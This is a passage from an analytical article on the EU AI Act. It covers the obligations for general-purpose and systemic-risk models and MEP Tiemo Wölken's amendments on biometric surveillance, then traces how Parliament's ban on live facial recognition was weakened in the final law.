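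Under Article 53 of the Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on their models, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of their training data. The duty to inform other companies resembles amendment 760. Under Article 25, a company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one becomes its provider, which is similar to amendment 467. But the Act does not require developers to register every general-purpose model, and it exempts many open-source models from the documentation and information duties.

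Article 55 sets stricter rules for models with systemic risk. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, meaning calculations with decimal numbers. A common way to estimate this figure is to multiply the number of adjustable values in the model by the number of words or word fragments in its training data, and then by six. For a model with 100 billion values and 10 trillion fragments, this gives 6 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, but doubling the data would take it above.

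The threshold is easy to apply, but as Bitkom had objected, it measures the scale of training rather than the harm a model can do. The Commission can also designate smaller models if their capabilities or reach justify it. Hacker estimated that training the 2023 version of ChatGPT took about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold. Without such a designation, the Act would not have required OpenAI to test that model for the discriminatory answers and weak filters that Wölken had criticised. It does require such testing for newer and larger models.

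At a January 2024 briefing (Science Media Center, 2024), Hacker concluded that the three governments' opposition had very probably failed. Bitkom (2023) complained that the deal went too far on generative AI, while Aleph Alpha (2023) cautiously welcomed it because late changes seemed likely to prevent overregulation in some areas. The law includes a weaker version of the codes the governments preferred, since developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

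The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and order its developer to reduce risks, restrict the model's availability in the EU or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

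## Where did he stand on biometric surveillance and on the final deal?

Wölken voted for the final AI Act on 13 March 2024, although it allowed police to use live facial recognition in public places in three situations. Nine months earlier, Parliament had wanted to ban this outright. None of his 165 amendments would have rewritten the ban, and he made no known public statement on biometric surveillance or on the deal of December 2023.

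### The biometric amendments

Article 5 of the Commission's proposal lists forbidden practices, including live identification by police. Of the amendments that Parltrack credits to Wölken, only number 558 changes that article. It says that the bans do not displace other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination. Facial recognition not covered by the AI Act's ban could therefore still have been illegal. Article 5 of the final Act has a shorter provision to the same effect.

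Amendment 490 would have added the words "or virtual" to the definition of a publicly accessible space, which the Commission had limited to physical places. The ban would then have covered police running live facial recognition on a public video stream, for example, but not police searching photographs that people had already posted, because such a search is not live. Recital 9 of the proposal expressly excluded online spaces, and none of Wölken's amendments changed it, so the law would have contradicted itself. The definition in the final Act covers only physical places.

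The Commission had already proposed that at least two people confirm any match the system reported before anyone acted on it. Amendment 685 required these people to have "the necessary competence, training and authority". Such checks matter because false alerts can easily outnumber correct ones. If 100,000 people pass through a station in a day, police are looking for one of them, and the system wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, it will produce about 100 false alerts and at most one correct one.

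Article 14 of the final Act contains the amendment's phrase, but this is weak evidence of Wölken's influence because the Commission had already used the same words about human oversight in recital 48. The Act lets EU or national law waive the two-person check for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

Amendment 409 refers to remote biometric identification systems "to the extent they are not prohibited", but those words come from the Commission's recital 64. The Commission wanted to limit outside assessment of most listed high-risk systems "in an initial phase", and the amendment's visible change was to set this phase at one year. Both versions required an outside assessor for biometric identification systems.

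Amendment 454 might have had more practical effect than any of these. The Act was not to apply to foreign authorities that used AI under police cooperation agreements with the EU. The amendment would have stopped European authorities from obtaining or using a prohibited system through such an agreement, unless the foreign authority adopted similar safeguards. Without it, a European police force could have asked a foreign partner to use AI in ways the Act prohibited in the EU.

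All these amendments left the Commission's three exceptions for live identification in place, but Wölken may not have approved of them. He could leave the subject to Birgit Sippel and Petar Vitanov, his group's members on the Civil Liberties Committee, which dealt with policing.

### Parliament's votes for a ban

Parliament first called for a ban on biometric mass surveillance in October 2021, in a non-binding resolution on AI in criminal law. According to Greens/EFA's *European Parliament votes for ban on biometric mass surveillance* (2021), the resolution opposed AI-based predictive policing and any police processing of biometric data that would lead to mass surveillance in public places. Parliament adopted it by 377 votes to 248, according to *MEPs*, a news item from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The item also quotes Vitanov's view that facial recognition had proved ineffective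 and often led to discrimination.

By September 2022 the Socialists and Democrats, the Greens and the liberal Renew group all supported a ban in the AI Act, according to Biometric Update's *EU parliament majority now in favor of banning AI surveillance in public*. Renew's co-rapporteur, Dragoş Tudorache, had opposed a ban earlier that year.

While Parliament was still working out its position, the German Pirate Party member Patrick Breyer moderated a meeting of members and campaigners who wanted a strict ban on biometric surveillance. Breyer's *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States* lists Brando Benifei, Vitanov and Sippel among the speakers, but not Wölken. Benifei, the other co-rapporteur, objected that the Commission's ban did not cover private spaces or searches of recordings. Sippel said she could not accept such systems even if they never made a mistake.

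The centre-right European People's Party (EPP) opposed a total ban, so the lead committees voted on it separately in May 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei confident of support from European Parliament*. Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates* reported that in June the EPP tried to add exceptions for cases such as terrorist attacks and missing people. There is a strong case for such exceptions, because a total ban would prevent the police from trying to find an abducted child with station cameras, even if the cameras could do so within the hour. But to look for one child, the system must scan the face of everyone who passes. Benifei told the plenary that the cameras had no proven benefit for public safety but proven risks of abuse, discrimination and error, according to the European Parliament's *Législation sur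 l'intelligence artificielle* (2023).

The full Parliament endorsed the ban by 335 votes to 235 and rejected an amendment that would have opened the way to exceptions, according to *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces* (Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, 2023). Wölken probably voted for the ban, but this is an inference from his group's support for it. Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso give only totals, as does the IAPP for 2021, and HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023) lists the June votes on Article 5 without names.

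### What changed in the trilogue

The final rules on live identification are much closer to the Commission's proposal than to Parliament's position. On searches of recordings, Parliament won some limits that the Commission had not proposed.

| Use in public places | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification by police | Ban with three exceptions | Complete ban | Ban with three exceptions, for a shorter list of crimes |
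| Live identification by others, such as shops | High-risk, no ban | Complete ban | High-risk, no ban |
| Police searches of recordings | High-risk, no special authorisation | Only for serious crimes, after a judge's approval | For any crime, usually with authorisation |

The final Act keeps the Commission's three exceptions with some changes. According to Parliament's press release on the December deal, *Artificial intelligence act*, police may search for victims only in cases of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The Act itself also lets them search for missing people. They may look for a suspect only if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years, instead of the Commission's three, and is on a list that includes murder, rape and armed robbery. The exception for terrorism and threats to life changed little.

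A judge or an independent administrative authority must authorise each use in advance. In an urgent case the police may start first, but they must request authorisation within 24 hours, and if it is refused, they must stop and delete the data. The authorisation must limit the time, the place and the people sought. Police may use these powers only in a country that has passed its own law permitting it, and each country may set stricter conditions.

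The rules for searching recordings are weaker. The press release said police would use such searches strictly to find someone convicted or suspected of "a serious crime", but Article 26 of the Act mentions only "a criminal offence". Police must request authorisation within 48 hours of starting the search, but they need none for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts directly linked to the offence.

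If a camera films an unknown man spraying graffiti, police can compare his face with a database without authorisation under the Act, provided that national law permits it. They need authorisation to then trace his movements through other recordings from the city. Under Parliament's text, graffiti would not have justified either search.

The limits on searches of recordings also start later than the ban on live identification, which has applied since February 2025. They are in Article 26, one of the high-risk rules that the EU has postponed to 2 December 2027, according to Greens/EFA's *AI trilogue* (2026). Until then, police searches of recordings depend on national law and EU data protection rules.

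Parliament did obtain other bans that the Commission had not proposed. The Act forbids building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras. It also forbids emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and using biometric data to infer characteristics such as a person's religion or sexual orientation.

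### Wölken's vote and his group's verdict

The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2024) lists Wölken among the 523 members who voted for the Act on 13 March 2024, with 46 against and 49 abstaining. *Artificial intelligence act* shows that 129 of the 130 Socialists and Democrats who took part voted in favour and one abstained.

Members voted on the whole agreement at once, so Wölken could not support the rest of the Act and reject the exceptions for the police. Sippel, who had called such systems unacceptable, also voted in favour. Wölken could have abstained, as Sippel and three other German Social Democrats did in the previous vote that day, on the European Media Freedom Act, which Wölken and most of their group voted for. His vote on the AI Act is good evidence that he preferred it to no law at all, but it does not show what he thought of the biometric compromise.

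His group gave its view on the day of the vote in a statement that EU Reporter published as *World's first-ever regulation on Artificial Intelligence becomes a reality*. The statement quotes Benifei and Vitanov, but not Wölken. Benifei said that the group had defended fundamental rights "without making any concessions" and that "We delivered what we promised!" Vitanov said that the group had protected those rights despite immense pressure from industry and some member states.

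This is too generous to the deal. In June 2023 the S&D Group's *Under S&D leadership, Europe paves the way towards human-centric Artificial Intelligence* put the ban on live facial recognition in public first in its list of achievements, but the March 2024 statement does not mention it. Benifei also said that AI would not be able to predict whether a person might commit a crime, but the Act forbids such predictions only when they are based solely on profiling or personality traits. The group may have defended its principles in every round, as he said, but it accepted a result it had campaigned against.

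### The case for the deal and the case against it

In SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *„Ja“ zum europäischen AI Act* (2024), Wölken's party colleagues in the German parliament said they had wanted extensive bans on biometric surveillance, but that it would be "fatal" to throw away the good results of years of negotiation. They also pointed out that Germany could still pass stricter rules on biometric identification, and promised to use that option. Thierry Breton, the European commissioner responsible for the single market, called the Act "the world's 1st comprehensive, binding rules for trusted AI", according to Brussels Signal's *Digital enforcer Breton takes a bow as European Parliament approves AI Act* (2024), but being first is a weaker argument for accepting any particular compromise.

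Breyer thought the deal was worse than that. In the press release *Pirates*, he argued that Parliament had set out to ban biometric mass surveillance and was "ending up legitimising it". He called the Act an instruction manual for governments that wanted to introduce such surveillance. His Czech colleague Marcel Kolaja had drafted the Culture Committee's opinion on the Act. Kolaja welcomed its rules on software that monitors students during online exams, but decided that the negatives outweighed the positives. All four Pirate members voted against the Act.

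The word "legitimising" is partly fair, because a government that wants to introduce live identification can now cite an EU law that describes when it is acceptable. AlgorithmWatch's *Offener Brief* (2024), an open letter to members of the Bundestag, warned that the wide exceptions would invite governments to expand public surveillance. Amnesty International's *EU* called the failure to agree a full ban a "hugely missed opportunity". But the Act does not itself authorise any police force to use facial recognition, and countries that want live identification must meet conditions that EU law did not previously impose.

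In *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe*, Breyer objected that police could now search recordings for petty offences, for instance to prosecute homeless people for trespassing. The wording of Article 26 supports him, although each search must concern a specific offence. He also argued that any public space could be under permanent live surveillance, because over 6,000 people were wanted under European arrest warrants for the listed crimes. That conclusion goes too far, because an authority has to approve each use for a limited time and place, and a warrant issued somewhere in Europe is a poor reason to expect the suspect at a particular station. However, the Act sets no limit on the number of authorisations, so the extent of surveillance depends largely on how strict the authorities are.

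Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, had negotiated the Act for Renew. In January 2024 she called it "unspeakable" that the Spanish Council presidency had made the final text depart from the trilogue agreement on crucial points, Table.Media reported. One difference between the announced deal and the final law is the dropped limit to serious crimes, which Breyer also criticised. Parliament had the final text before it voted and could have rejected it, but that would have put the whole Act at risk shortly before the European elections of June 2024. Hahn and her four FDP colleagues abstained in March.

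The SPD's argument that Germany could do better than the Act depended on who governed. The SPD-led coalition agreed not to use the remaining loopholes for biometric surveillance, according to heise online's *Data protection amendment*. That coalition collapsed in November 2024. In the summer of 2025, Hesse, where the SPD governs as junior partner to the Christian Democrats, became the first German state to use live facial recognition, around Frankfurt's main station. In a Bundestag motion, the Left called this a "Dammbruch" (the bursting of a dam).
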